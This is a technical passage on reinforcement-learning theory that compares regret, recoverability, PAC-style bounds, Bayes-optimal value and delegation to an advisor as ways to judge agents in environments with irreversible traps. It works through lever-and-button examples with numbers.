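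Leike and colleagues note that agents which simply maximise expected reward are generally not asymptotically optimal. When there are traps, this may be a strength. Suppose an agent has found the lever that pays 0.9 and believes the exit leads either to a reward of 0 for ever or to a reward of 1 for ever. Staying is worth 90. Leaving is worth 99 times the probability that the exit is good, so the agent stays unless that probability is above about 91 per cent. If the exit is good and the agent stays, it forgoes 9 units of value at every step and never finds out, so it fails the criterion of asymptotic optimality. An agent that satisfies the criterion has to try the exit, and loses all 90 if the exit leads to the reward of 0.

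## Regret: comparing total reward with the best from the start

Unlike average loss and asymptotic optimality, regret in its usual sense fixes the comparison at the first step, so the reward that a trap destroys still counts once the agent is inside. Leike and colleagues define the regret of a policy π over T steps in an environment μ as

R_T(π, μ) = max E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T under π′] − E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T under π],

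where the maximum is over all policies π′, including those that use knowledge of μ and T. Both policies start from the empty history and produce their own paths. There is no discounting, so a reward at step 9,000 counts as much as one at step 1.

*Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Jaksch, Ortner and Auer, 2010) contrasts this measure with Strehl and Littman's approach, which compares rewards along the learner's path instead of the optimal policy's path. The paper points out that with a discount factor of 0, an agent that always takes the largest immediate reward has no regret along its own path, even if it never moves to the states with the best rewards.

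### Levers and buttons over T steps

In environment k of the hundred-lever example, the best policy earns T. The search misses only the first k − 1 rewards, so its regret is at most 99. The exit's regret is T in every environment.

| Steps T | Search, worst environment | Search, average | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 9.45 | 10 |
| 100 | 99 | 49.5 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 99 | 49.5 | 10,000 |

At T = 100 the two agents are almost level in the worst case. In environment 100 the search spends 99 of its 100 steps on useless levers and receives a single reward. It could then earn 1 at every later step, but the run ends first. Up to T = 99 the two agents tie in this environment. The exit never earns more than the search, at any T or in any environment, because the exit earns 0 and no policy can earn less.

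Because regret depends so much on T, researchers usually ask how fast it grows. Regret is sublinear if the average loss per step, R_T/T, tends to zero, and linear if regret stays proportional to T. The search's regret is sublinear because it stops growing at 99, while the exit's regret is linear. Leike and colleagues call a class of environments learnable if some algorithm guarantees sublinear regret in it. The hundred-lever class is learnable by this definition.

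Regret also counts the reward lost after an exit that comes too late to matter under discounting. The agent in environment 1 that pulls the right lever until it leaves at step 1,000 loses only 0.004 of its discounted value from the start, but its regret rises from 0 at T = 999 to 9,001 at T = 10,000.

The two-button example is harder because every policy has expected regret of at least T/2 in one of the two environments. For T = 10,000, the four policies discussed earlier have the following expected regret.

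| Policy | Left button good | Right button good |
|---|---|---|
| One coin toss, then the same button | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Left first, then left again if it pays | 0 | 10,000 |
| Left once, then right | 9,999 | 10,000 |
| A new coin toss before every press | 9,999 | 9,999 |

All four agents have linear regret in their worst environment, so the growth rate does not separate the careful agents from the careless ones. The actual amounts are more informative, since the agent that tosses a coin once has half the worst-case regret of the others. But comparing only the worst cases also puts the agent that keeps tossing coins one unit ahead of the agent that presses left and stays, even though the first is certain to end up in the trap and the second loses nothing in one of the two environments.

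If the safe third button gives a reward of 0.99 per step, an agent that presses nothing else has a regret of 100 over 10,000 steps in both environments, compared with 5,000 for the coin toss. Regret therefore ranks the safe agent higher, which corrects the ranking given by the count of mistakes. But the safe agent's regret stays at 1 per cent of T however long the run, so someone who asks only for sublinear regret would reject both agents.

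Kosoy introduces traps as states that force regret to grow at least linearly once the agent reaches them. Bartlett and Tewari (2012), in *REGAL*, state that no regret guarantee is possible for MDPs in general "unless we modify our criterion", because the agent may be in a state from which it cannot reach the best rewards. They keep the criterion and restrict the class of environments, as most researchers do.

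### Communicating environments and the diameter

An MDP is communicating if, for any two states, some policy takes the agent from the first to the second. This rules out every trap, known or unknown, since the agent can always get back to where it was. Jaksch and colleagues measure how long that takes by the diameter,

D = max over pairs s ≠ s′ of (min over policies of the expected number of steps from s to s′).

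The room with the levers and the exit has an infinite diameter, because no policy leads back in. Suppose instead that each step outside has a 1 in 1,000 chance of returning the agent to the room. The diameter is then 1,000, and an agent that knows the right lever loses about 1,001 rewards by using the exit once, instead of all its remaining rewards. Jaksch and colleagues say that useful regret bounds seem to need a finite diameter because exploration can take the learner into a bad part of the environment, and it may need up to D steps to get out.

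Their algorithm, UCRL2, is a variant of UCRL and likewise plans for the most favourable MDP compatible with its data, here the one with the highest achievable average reward. It divides one continuous run into episodes, with no resets between them, and computes a new policy at the start of each. An episode ends when the agent has taken some action in some state as many times during that episode as in all earlier episodes combined.

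For S states and A actions, UCRL2's regret is, with probability at least 1 − δ and for every T greater than 1, at most

34 · D · S · √(A · T · ln(T/δ)).

Here regret means Tρ* minus the rewards received, where ρ* is the best long-run average reward. In a communicating MDP, ρ* is the same from every starting state, and Tρ* differs from the best expected total over T steps by at most the order of D. Jaksch and colleagues also prove that for any algorithm there is an MDP of given size and diameter in which its expected regret is at least 0.015 · √(DSAT), once T is large enough. Their upper bound's dependence on T is therefore optimal up to a logarithmic factor. They calculate that the guarantees for E³ and R-MAX translate into regret of order T^(2/3) at best. At a million steps, T^(2/3) is 10,000, while √T is 1,000.

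The bound is weak for short runs. No agent's regret can exceed T, so the bound is useful only once it drops below T. In the room with the slow return, which has two states and 101 actions, this takes about 16 trillion steps at δ = 0.05. If the agent gets back after 10 steps on average instead of 1,000, it takes about 1.1 billion steps.

With a permanent exit, the bound is infinite, and UCRL2's regret grows linearly once it takes the exit. If the good lever gives a reward of 0.9, UCRL2 eventually does so because the exit is untried, just as R-MAX leaves a button that gives 0.9 to press an untried one.

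### Weakly communicating environments

Bartlett and Tewari work with a somewhat larger class, the weakly communicating MDPs. The states of such an MDP fall into two sets. Within one set, the agent can get from any state to any other. The states in the other set are transient, meaning the agent eventually leaves them for good, whatever policy it follows. An entrance hall would be transient if every action in it led into the main building, with no way back.

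This condition allows irreversible moves, but only those that the agent must eventually make under any policy. It still excludes the exit, because an agent can stay in the room for ever by pulling levers and cannot return once it has left. Under this condition, the best long-run average reward is again the same from every state. *Span-Based Optimal Sample Complexity for Weakly Communicating and General Average Reward MDPs* (2024) notes that the best average can differ between states in general MDPs. It differs in the hundred-lever example, where it is 1 in the room and 0 outside.

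Bartlett and Tewari also replace the diameter by a smaller quantity, the span, which is the difference in long-run total reward between starting in the best state and starting in the worst. In the room with the slow return, the span is 1,000, the same as the diameter, if the outside gives no reward. If the outside gives a reward of 0.9 per step, the agent still needs 1,000 steps to return but loses only 0.1 at each, so the span is 100. Their regret bound is of order H · S · √(AT), up to a logarithmic factor, where H is an upper limit on the span that the agent must know in advance.

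Recent work has improved these results but still assumes that the MDP is communicating or weakly communicating. *Achieving Tractable Minimax Optimal Regret in Average Reward MDPs* (2024) gives a computationally practical algorithm for weakly communicating MDPs whose worst-case regret matches the known lower bound. *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (2025) describes an algorithm with regret K(M) · ln T plus smaller terms in every communicating MDP M, where the constant K(M) is the best that any reasonable algorithm can achieve. *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* (2026) studies weakly communicating problems in which the agent must also keep certain quantities other than reward within limits.

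### States that the agent can never reach

Like a trap, a state that the agent can never reach makes the diameter infinite. Such states are common because designers often describe an environment by listing all combinations of a few variables. Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric (2018), in *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes*, give the example of a standard taxi problem whose states combine the taxi's position, the passenger's position and the destination. Of its 500 states, 100 cannot be reached from any start.

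UCRL assumes that a state it has never visited gives the maximum reward and that it has some chance of getting there. It therefore keeps trying to reach that state, and its regret grows linearly. Fruit and colleagues propose a modified version, TUCRL, which assumes that an action might lead to an unvisited state only if it has tried that action fewer than about √(t/(SA)) times by step t. With S = 500 states and, say, A = 6 actions, that is about 18 tries after a million steps and 183 after 100 million. Because the threshold rises, TUCRL occasionally returns to actions it had ruled out as routes to unvisited states. In the taxi problem, UCRL's regret grew linearly over the experiment, while TUCRL learnt to act well. With the unreachable states removed, the two performed similarly.

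TUCRL's regret grows as √T, and the leading term of the bound depends only on the diameter of the reachable part of the MDP. In their abstract, Fruit and colleagues claim efficient exploration in "any finite Markov Decision Process", but their theorem assumes that the agent starts in a set of states among which it can always move back and forth. In a general MDP, this set must contain every state the agent can reach, so the environment can contain traps only where the agent can't reach them. They describe the assumption as fairly common in practice, since any problem with resets satisfies it.

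Fruit and colleagues also show that not knowing which states are reachable can increase regret. In their example, action b moves the agent from state x to a better state y with probability ε. If ε is positive, the best average reward is 1. If ε is 0, y is unreachable, and the best the agent can do is take action d for an average of 1/2. No number of failed attempts proves that ε is 0, so an algorithm that finds y reasonably quickly whenever ε is positive must keep trying b. Fruit and colleagues prove that the regret of such an algorithm cannot be logarithmic when y is unreachable. Each attempt in this example loses only a little time, but if b also had a small chance of leading into a trap, an agent that kept trying it would eventually end up there.

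### Recoverability

Leike and colleagues needed a condition for environments that are not MDPs, where the agent may never see the same situation twice and "getting back to a state" has no clear meaning. Their condition concerns values instead. With values rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, an environment is recoverable if

sup over π of | E[V*(h_t) under π*] − E[V*(h_t) under π] | → 0 as t → ∞,

where π* is the optimal policy. Let the worst possible policy act for t − 1 steps and then hand over to the optimal one. The condition requires that, for late enough handovers, the optimal policy can expect almost as much from then on as if it had been in charge from the beginning.

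Unlike the count of mistakes, recoverability compares values at two different histories, so it accounts for the loss due to the state reached. In the hundred-lever example, the optimal policy always has a future value of 1, while an agent that has left has 0, so the difference stays at 1 permanently. An environment can be recoverable despite an irreversible step if that step loses no value, such as going through a one-way door to a second room whose lever also gives a reward of 1. If that lever gives 0.9, the difference stays at 0.1 and the environment is not recoverable.

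Leike and colleagues prove that, in recoverable environments, a policy that is asymptotically optimal in mean has sublinear regret if the discounting meets some conditions discussed below. The proof combines the two kinds of loss.

1. Asymptotic optimality makes the agent's value approach the optimal value on its own path.
2. Recoverability makes the optimal value on the agent's path approach the optimal value on any other policy's path. From some step t₀ on, the agent's expected discounted reward is therefore within a small ε of what any rival can expect at the same step.
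3. This limits the undiscounted difference over T steps to roughly t₀ + εT + H_T, where H_T is the effective horizon at step T. Dividing by T leaves little more than ε, as long as H_T grows more slowly than T.

Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean, so it has sublinear regret in every recoverable environment of a countable class. The theorem gives no rate for the regret. Sublinear regret does not imply asymptotic optimality in mean. For example, an agent that chooses a worthless action at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on has logarithmic regret, but the gap between its value and the optimal value does not converge to zero.

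### Why the horizon has to grow

With a constant discount factor, recoverability is a much stronger condition than it looks, and even a communicating environment can fail to meet it. The room with the slow return is an example at γ = 0.99. An agent outside the room waits 1,000 steps on average to return, far beyond its effective horizon, so even the best policy has a rescaled value of only 0.09 there, compared with 1 in the room. This gap does not shrink over time, so the environment is not recoverable.

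Leike and colleagues therefore let the discounting change over time so that the agent looks further ahead as it ages. One choice gives the reward at step t the weight e^(−√t)/√t. The total weight remaining after step t is about 2e^(−√t). We can use this to work out how far ahead the agent looks and how much it loses by being outside.

| Step t | Steps ahead that carry 99 per cent of the weight | As a share of t | Value lost by being outside |
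|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 940 | 9.4% | 0.83 |
| 1 million | 9,200 | 0.92% | 0.33 |
| 100 million | 92,000 | 0.09% | 0.05 |

As the horizon lengthens, the loss from a 1,000-step wait tends to zero, but the loss from a permanent exit remains the full value of 1. Leike and colleagues remark that with a growing horizon, every weakly communicating environment with finitely many states is recoverable, even if the agent observes the state only partially.

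The horizon must not grow too fast either. If it were always a tenth of the agent's age, for example, the agent could repeatedly spend a fixed share of the horizon exploring, and this exploration would take up a fixed share of all its steps. The theorem also requires the weights to be always positive and never increasing, because an agent has no reason to avoid large losses at steps with little or no weight.

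Without recoverability, even the optimal discounted policy can have linear regret. Suppose one lever gives a reward of 0.5 per step forever, and another gives 1 per step for 100 steps and then 0 forever. At γ = 0.99, the first has a discounted value of 50 and the second 63.4, so the optimal discounted policy takes the second. Over 10,000 steps it earns a total reward of 100. The best undiscounted policy pulls the first lever for 9,900 steps, switches for the last 100 and earns 5,050. The discounted agent has enough information to do the same, but it takes the second lever at the start because it discounts later rewards.

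### Whether the assumptions solve the trap problem

These assumptions rule out traps. In a communicating MDP, the agent can get from any state to any other. In a weakly communicating one, any irreversible change is one the agent could not have avoided, and in a recoverable environment, no loss of value is permanent. The bounds are useful where such conditions hold, as in a game that restarts, but they give no information about how an agent should behave near a trap.

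The assumptions also exclude more cases than regret requires. All three rule out the hundred-lever example, even though the search has a regret of at most 99 there. Regret still works as a measure when a trap is known, because an agent can avoid the trap and the comparison from the start penalises one that doesn't. Changing the comparison is therefore enough for known traps, and the assumptions are necessary only for unknown traps, where sublinear regret is impossible.

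Under these assumptions, the choice of comparison matters much less. If the agent can always recover, then over a long enough horizon the best it can still achieve is never far below the best it could have achieved from the start. Leike's theorem depends on this to turn a guarantee from the current history into one from the start. Good results in communicating environments are therefore no evidence that a measure is sound where losses are permanent.

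Guarantees weaker than sublinear regret are possible. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (Wang and Si, 2026) studies agents that face a known set of possible MDPs and want the highest long-run average reward in the worst of them. Wang and Si prove that any policy with sublinear regret across the whole set achieves this, and that weak communication guarantees that such a policy exists. They also construct a case without such a condition in which every policy has linear regret.

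But a best worst-case policy can exist even then. Suppose there are two risky buttons and a safe one that gives a reward of 0.6. Pressing only the safe button guarantees an average of 0.6, and no policy guarantees more. The cautious agent is therefore optimal by worst-case average, although its regret grows by 0.4 at every step. Wang and Si warn that a long-run average can hide arbitrarily poor early performance, so this standard would also accept an agent that wastes its first million steps before settling on the safe button.

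Kosoy and Plaut and colleagues keep the traps and the demand for sublinear regret, and instead let the agent ask for help.

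## Value from the start: repeated episodes and expected value under a prior

Regret compares an agent with the optimal policy from the first step, but with an unknown trap, every policy has linear regret in at least one environment. Two other approaches also judge an agent by its value from a fixed starting point. One returns the agent to the start repeatedly, and the other averages its value over the environments it might be in.

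### Learning with a reset

*Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Fiechter, 1994) gives the learner a reset, which ends the current run and starts a new one from a fixed initial state. The learner practises for a while and then outputs a policy. With probability at least 1 − δ, this policy's value from the initial state must be within ε of the optimum. Fiechter's algorithm achieves this in time polynomial in the number of states, the number of actions, the largest reward, 1/ε, 1/δ and 1/(1 − γ).

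An agent that takes the exit from the room with the levers and then halts meets Kearns and Singh's criterion, because that criterion measures the policy's value from the state where the agent halts. The same agent fails Fiechter's criterion, because the policy "take the exit" is worth 0 from the initial state, where 100 is possible, and nothing the agent does during practice can lower that 100.

The criterion covers only the delivered policy, so it puts no limit on how badly the agent does while practising. Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017), in *Unifying PAC and Regret*, use a count that includes the practice. They divide the agent's experience into episodes of H steps, each beginning in a fresh initial state, and add up the rewards within an episode without discounting. If the agent follows policy π_k in episode k, its gap in that episode is

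Δ_k = (highest expected total reward of any policy in one episode) − (expected total reward of π_k).

An episode is bad if Δ_k > ε, and N_ε is the number of bad episodes. An algorithm is PAC in this setting if, with probability at least 1 − δ, N_ε stays below a polynomial in S, A, H, 1/ε and log(1/δ), where S and A are again the numbers of states and actions.

Suppose an episode in the room with the levers lasts 100 steps. The best policy gets a total reward of 100 per episode. In environment 100, where the last lever gives the reward, the agents below lose these amounts of reward over 1,000 episodes.

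| Agent | Bad episodes at ε = 0.1 | Total reward lost |
|---|---|---|
| Search, then the good lever | 1 | 99 |
| Exit in the first episode, then search | 2 | 199 |
| Search, but exit at the last step of every episode | 1,000 | 1,099 |
| Exit at the first step of every episode | 1,000 | 100,000 |

The search has at most one bad episode in any environment, while every episode is bad for the agent that always exits. This reverses the ranking by number of mistakes, where the exit scored 1 and the search 99. In the formal model of Dann and colleagues, the agent fixes its policy at the start of an episode and cannot react to rewards until the next one. That makes little difference here, because the agent can pull lever 1 at step 1, lever 2 at step 2 and so on. It then earns one reward in every environment and knows which lever to pull from the second episode on.

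Resetting the environment after each episode limits the regret from an unknown trap. In the two-button example, an agent can toss a coin to choose a button in the first episode, observe the result, and press the good button in every later episode. It has at most one bad episode, so its expected regret is 50 however many episodes follow. Without the reset, its expected regret over 10,000 steps was 5,000.

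### Uniform-PAC

The count of bad episodes still depends on a chosen ε, and a loss of 1 adds as much to it as a loss of 100. Dann and colleagues object that an algorithm can satisfy a PAC bound for one ε and still be ε/2 below the optimum in every episode. Many algorithms do this because they stop learning once they find an ε-optimal policy.

Regret has a different weakness. It only adds up losses, so it does not distinguish a few severe failures from many slight ones. Dann and colleagues give the example of drug treatment, where rare severe complications and frequent minor side effects can produce the same total regret. An algorithm with the best possible regret bound may also have infinitely many bad episodes, as long as they become rare.

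Their stronger criterion, Uniform-PAC, requires one run of the algorithm to satisfy a bound for every accuracy at once. With probability at least 1 − δ,

N_ε ≤ F(S, A, H, 1/ε, log(1/δ)) for all ε > 0,

where F is a polynomial. An algorithm with this property cannot settle for being slightly wrong, because some smaller ε would count all of its later episodes as bad. With probability at least 1 − δ, its policies therefore converge to the optimum.

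A Uniform-PAC bound also limits regret. Suppose that N_ε is at most C/ε² for every ε, and arrange the gaps of the first T episodes from largest to smallest. If the kth largest gap exceeds ε, at least k episodes do, so k is at most C/ε². The kth largest gap is therefore at most √(C/k), and the sum of all T gaps is at most

√C · (1 + 1/√2 + 1/√3 + … + 1/√T) ≤ 2√(CT).

If the bound on bad episodes holds for only one ε, the agent may lose almost ε in every remaining episode, so its regret can grow linearly. A bound that holds for all ε at once also implies a bound on regret, which is why Steier treats this link as one of the foundations of recent PAC theory.

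The regret bound holds only with high probability, and Dann and colleagues prove that this restriction is unavoidable. An agent choosing between two slot machines, the first of which pays out slightly more often, must eventually stop playing the second if it is to have only finitely many bad episodes. If the second machine were instead the better one, the agent would still have some chance of seeing the same results through bad luck and stopping, so its expected regret would be linear. Therefore no algorithm can guarantee both sublinear expected regret and, for small ε, a finite PAC bound.

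Their algorithm, UBEV, chooses actions optimistically, like UCRL, but calculates uncertainty differently. Other optimistic algorithms that keep learning typically use an uncertainty of about √(ln T/n) for an action they have tried n times by episode T. This grows with T even when the agent doesn't take the action, so the agent returns to it infinitely often, at longer and longer intervals, even if it leads into a trap. UBEV's uncertainty is about √(ln ln n/n), apart from a constant in the numerator. Because this depends only on n, UBEV stops entering the trap after a finite number of visits with probability at least 1 − δ.

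Requiring a bound at every ε would not by itself make the trap unattractive. If we apply this requirement to Kakade's count in a single run without resets, the exit in environment 100 has fewer mistakes than the search at every ε below about 62.7, and the search has fewer only when ε is between about 63 and 100. At smaller ε, the search does better only with the fixed starting point. Dann and colleagues note that their definition does not apply directly to problems without episodes, and leave an extension to future work.

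### What the reset hides

These criteria can handle traps because a reset returns the agent to the room when each episode ends. If the agent takes the exit, it gets a reward of 0 only for the rest of that episode. Dann and colleagues therefore take the diameter to be H when they compare UBEV with UCRL2, although the same room without a reset has an infinite diameter.

A fatal error in one episode therefore counts like any other bad episode. Suppose a room has 100 buttons, of which one gives a reward of 1 per press and the other 99 lead into the trap. A systematic agent may enter the trap in 99 episodes before it knows which button is good. If the 99 fatal buttons were instead harmless and gave 0 reward, an agent that stuck to one button per episode would also have up to 99 bad episodes and lose 100 in each. Any count based on the gaps Δ_k would therefore be the same in both cases.

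General guarantees permit far more failures than that. For two states, 101 actions, 100 steps and ε = 0.1, the bound for UBEV allows about four trillion bad episodes, before constants and logarithms. Steier reports that the best possible rate for learning an ε-optimal policy in a finite MDP is of order SAH³/ε², which is about 20 billion episodes here. Such a bound does not separately limit how many of the bad episodes may be fatal.

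Whether this matters depends on what an episode is. In a simulator or a game, the reset is real and a fall into the trap only wastes time. In the medical example, each episode might be one patient. The learner starts afresh with the next patient, but a patient who has died does not return. The count is still meaningful as the number of patients who received clearly worse treatment than was possible, and a doctor would want N_ε to be small at large ε. A single robot at the top of a stairwell, however, has no second episode. Strehl and Littman remark that the most natural reinforcement learning problems have no reset, and that assuming one makes learning easier. With a reset, an agent can, with high probability, find a good policy after an amount of experience that does not depend on the number of states, which is in general impossible without one.

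### Expected value under a prior

An agent with only one life can still compare policies before its first step if it is willing to say how likely each environment is. Let w(ν) be the prior probability of environment ν. The expected value of a policy π is

W(π) = Σ w(ν) V_ν^π(h₁), summed over all environments ν in the class,

where V_ν^π(h₁) is the policy's value in ν from the first step. A policy that maximises W is Bayes-optimal, like the one that BayesExp follows when it is not exploring. For the class of all computable environments, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* shows that maximising this number is the same as having the highest Legg–Hutter intelligence for that prior.

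With equal probabilities for the hundred levers, the search has an expected value of 63.4, and the exit has an expected value of 0. No policy does better than the search, because an agent can rule out at most one lever per pull. If the agent gives lever 100 a probability of one half and divides the rest equally, it should pull lever 100 first, and its expected value rises to 81.5. Changing the prior can change the best order of the search, but it never makes the exit worthwhile.

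The same standard separates the policies for the two-button example. The table assumes that each button is equally likely to be the good one.

| Policy | Sample complexity at δ = 0.05 | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| One coin toss, then the same button | 1 | 50 |
| Left first, then left again if it pays | 1 | 50 |
| Left once, then right | 2 | 0.5 |
| A new coin toss before every press | 5 | 0.99 |

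The two careless policies now have almost no value, although they made nearly as few mistakes as the others. The first two policies, pressing left and tossing a coin, have the same expected value if the two environments are equally likely. If the left button is good with probability 0.6, pressing left is worth 60 and the coin toss is still worth 50. A designer who cares about the worst case would still prefer the coin toss, because it is worth 50 in either environment.

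### When a risk is worth taking

In a harder case, the agent has a safe button that always pays 0.5 and so is worth 50. It also has an untried button. With probability 1 − p this button pays 1 at every press and is worth 100, and with probability p it leads into a trap and is worth 0. Trying it has an expected value of 100(1 − p), so a Bayes-optimal agent should try it only if

100(1 − p) > 50, that is, if p < 1/2.

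The threshold depends on how much reward the agent could lose. If the safe button gives a reward of s per press, the agent should try the other one only if p is below 1 − s.

Other measures give no such threshold. As in the two-button example with a safe third button, an agent that never tries the risky button can make infinitely many mistakes and is not asymptotically optimal. Counting mistakes and asymptotic optimality therefore both favour trying it even at p = 0.99, where doing so has an expected value of 1 instead of 50. At s = 0.5, regret after T steps can be as high as T/2 whether or not the agent tries the button, so worst-case regret favours neither choice.

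Expected value also tells the agent what information is worth. Suppose it can spend one step, at a reward of 0, on an inspection that shows whether the untried button is fatal. It then presses the better button, and the whole plan is worth

0.99 × [100(1 − p) + 50p] = 99 − 49.5p.

At p = 1/2, inspecting first has an expected value of 74.25, against 50 for pressing either button without inspecting. Inspecting is the best choice when p is between about 2 and 99 per cent. Below that range the agent should press the untried button without inspecting it, and above that range it should press the other button. The agent can decide when to explore by maximising expected value, so it needs no separate rule for exploration.

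### The dogmatic prior

All this depends on p, and two designers who choose p = 0.4 and p = 0.6 will build agents that behave in opposite ways. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) construct a "dogmatic" prior for AIXI that gives every computable environment a positive probability, yet makes AIXI follow almost any policy its designer names.

The construction uses values rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Let π be any computable policy, let ξ be an ordinary mixture of all the environments, and let ε be a small positive number.

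1. Define an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ for as long as the agent follows π. After the first action that departs from π, ν gives a reward of 0 for ever.
2. Form a new mixture in which ν and ξ have weights in the ratio 1 to ε. Every environment in ξ still has a positive probability in the new mixture.
3. While the agent follows π, ν and ξ predict the same observations and rewards. Experience therefore never changes their relative weights, and the probability of ν stays at 1/(1 + ε).
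4. A departure from π is worth 0 in ν and at most 1 in ξ, so its expected value is at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. Following π is worth as much in the new mixture as in ξ.

As long as the agent expects more than ε from π, following π is the only optimal choice. At ε = 0.01, the agent is 99 per cent sure that any departure from π leads into a trap, and it keeps following π until it expects less than 1 per cent of the maximum value from doing so.

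A room with two levers shows the effect, with values on the scale used earlier. Lever 1 always gives a reward of 0.1, so its value is 10. Lever 2 in fact gives a reward of 1 and has a value of 100, but the agent assigns a 99 per cent probability that it leads into a trap. Under this prior, lever 2 has an expected value of 1, so the agent pulls lever 1 for ever. It forgoes nine-tenths of the available value and never receives evidence that lever 2 is safe.

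Leike and Hutter show that for any computable policy, including one that does nothing, some prior makes the Bayes-optimal agent earn nearly the same value as that policy in every environment. They also show that an agent predicting a sequence of bits can end up getting only a third of them right, which is worse than guessing at random, and that a dogmatic prior can keep an agent on any slot machine arm with a positive expected payoff.

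The construction depends on permanent loss. An agent that looks only one step ahead ignores the threat, because entering a trap barely reduces its immediate reward. The threat also fails, and the Bayes-optimal policy is strongly asymptotically optimal, if the class contains only ergodic MDPs, in which the agent can always recover, and the effective horizon grows without limit. A false belief about a trap persists because testing it seems to risk too much, but if the feared loss is only temporary, the risk eventually becomes small enough for the agent to test the belief.

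One reply is that nobody would choose such a prior, and Leike and Hutter call the universal machines behind their bad priors unnatural. A universal machine is a computer that can run any program, and AIXI's usual prior gives more weight to environments with shorter programs on the chosen machine. But nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. One proposal requires that short programs can translate between the chosen machine and a standard reference machine. At ε = 0.01, translating from the reference machine to the dogmatic one takes only 7 extra bits. Translating back requires a description of π, which is short if π is a simple policy such as doing nothing. The proposal also leaves open which reference machine to use.

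The choice of machine matters much less for pure prediction, where it changes the number of errors by at most a constant. A predictor sees the next symbol whatever it guessed, so the data correct a bad prior, whereas an agent sees only the results of its own actions. A bad prior can therefore stop the agent from taking the action whose result would correct that prior.

The objection is also weaker for small classes. In the hundred-lever example, no prior favours the exit. In the case with the safe button, the dependence on p is hard to call a defect, because each choice is better in one of the two environments and anyone choosing must weigh the environments somehow. The dogmatic prior is most damaging when designers have no evidence about the weights and the class is so large that almost any weights are possible.

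### Too little exploration

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) restates the problem of the dogmatic prior for AIXI and suggests adding an exploration component such as Thompson sampling. This suggestion responds to the broader objection that Bayes-optimal agents explore too little. Leike and Hutter cite Orseau's proof that AIXI is not asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. AIXI learns to predict the value of its own policy correctly, but generally not the value of actions it never takes. Leike and Hutter explain that a discounting agent has to start exploiting what it knows early, while it still depends heavily on its prior.

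More exploration can reduce expected reward even without traps. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* describes a class in which a known action gives slightly less than the maximum reward and an unknown one gives the maximum. We can build such a case by adding to the hundred levers one that gives 0.995 in every environment. Always pulling it is worth 99.5. Thompson sampling never chooses it, because the best policy in every environment is to pull the lever that gives 1. Even if Thompson sampling draws a new environment after each failed pull, its expected value is only 63.4. The Bayes-optimal agent always pulls the known lever. Its value stays 0.5 below the optimum, so it makes infinitely many mistakes at ε = 0.1, but it gets more reward on average than Thompson sampling.

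When an environment contains traps, exploring can leave an agent with permanently low reward. Leike and Hutter point out that BayesExp sometimes has to explore in ways that it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous. In the safe-button case with p = 0.6, the Bayes-optimal agent avoids such a risk because it has weighed the danger against the possible gain. But it would behave the same way if its belief that p = 0.6 were groundless, and because it never takes the risk, its own experience could never show whether the belief was justified.

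### Computing the best policy

Bayes-optimal policies can also be very hard to compute. An agent that knows its MDP can find the best policy in polynomial time. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* reviews results showing that if the agent cannot observe the full state, even deciding whether some policy reaches a given value is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. This holds even when the agent's actions never change the hidden state, as when the hidden state is which environment the agent is in.

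Without traps, Thompson sampling, also called posterior sampling, is often an approximation that needs little computation, because it has to solve only the one MDP it has drawn. A wrong draw wastes a limited amount of time and usually produces evidence against the environment drawn. For a short explicit list of MDPs without traps, the resulting loss becomes negligible as the agent's horizon grows.

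With traps, a single wrong draw can put the agent in a permanent low-reward state. In the safe-button example with p = 0.99, about one draw in a hundred is the environment where the untried button is good, and Thompson sampling then presses that button. Until then it presses the safe button, which provides no evidence, so the probabilities never change and the agent is certain to try the other button eventually. Drawing less often only delays this. When the agent does press the untried button, it is a trap with probability 0.99. If the agent draws a new environment at every step, its expected value is 25.4, against 50 for the Bayes-optimal policy.

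The difficulty extends beyond Thompson sampling. Suppose an agent travels a road with 100 forks, turning left or right at each, and cannot go back. There are m equally likely environments. In each, any one of three turns, at three different forks, leads onto a safe road, which pays 1 per step once the agent has passed the last fork. If the agent takes none of the three, it falls into a trap after the last fork. Until it reaches the safe road, it learns only that its turns so far have failed, so a deterministic policy amounts to a list of 100 turns fixed in advance. There are 2¹⁰⁰ such lists, or about 10³⁰.

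For an arbitrary number of forks, deciding whether any list is safe in all m environments is the satisfiability problem 3-SAT, with forks as variables and environments as clauses. 3-SAT is NP-complete, and nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for it. If a safe list exists, any list that fails in even one environment loses at least 1/m of the attainable value. An algorithm guaranteed to lose less than that would therefore also solve 3-SAT.

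If the last fork led back to the first instead of into a trap, the problem would be easy. The agent could turn left at every fork on the first round and right at every fork on the second. One of the two rounds must include a safe turn, so the agent would lose at most one round.

This hardness limits what an agent can compute, but anyone can still use expected value as a standard. To compare two given policies, a designer can draw environments from the prior, simulate both policies in each, and average the rewards. Good policies may also be easy to find even when the best one is hard to find. On the road with the forks, an agent that turns at random has a 1/8 chance of missing all three safe turns, so it reaches safety with probability 7/8.

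## Asking an advisor: guarantees when traps are unknown

No policy does well in both two-button environments, because it presses the left button first with the same probability in each. Someone who knows which button is fatal acts differently in the two environments. If the agent can watch that person before taking the risk, the impossibility proof no longer applies. The agent can then come close to the best policy from the start, without a reset or the assumption that the environment has no traps.

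### Handing over a step

In Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning, the agent has one extra action, which is to delegate. An advisor then chooses an ordinary action, which affects the environment exactly as if the agent had taken it. The agent sees the advisor's action and the state that follows. Delegated steps earn the usual rewards, so no reward is deducted for asking, and Kosoy counts the requests separately.

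The advisor must meet two conditions in every state. It must never take an action that destroys long-run value, and it must take an optimal action with probability above some fixed κ. The second condition is weak. In the hundred-lever example, an advisor who pulls levers at random and never takes the exit meets it for any κ below 1/100. Delegating every step to this advisor yields only 1 out of a possible 100, so the agent has to do better than the advisor it learns from.

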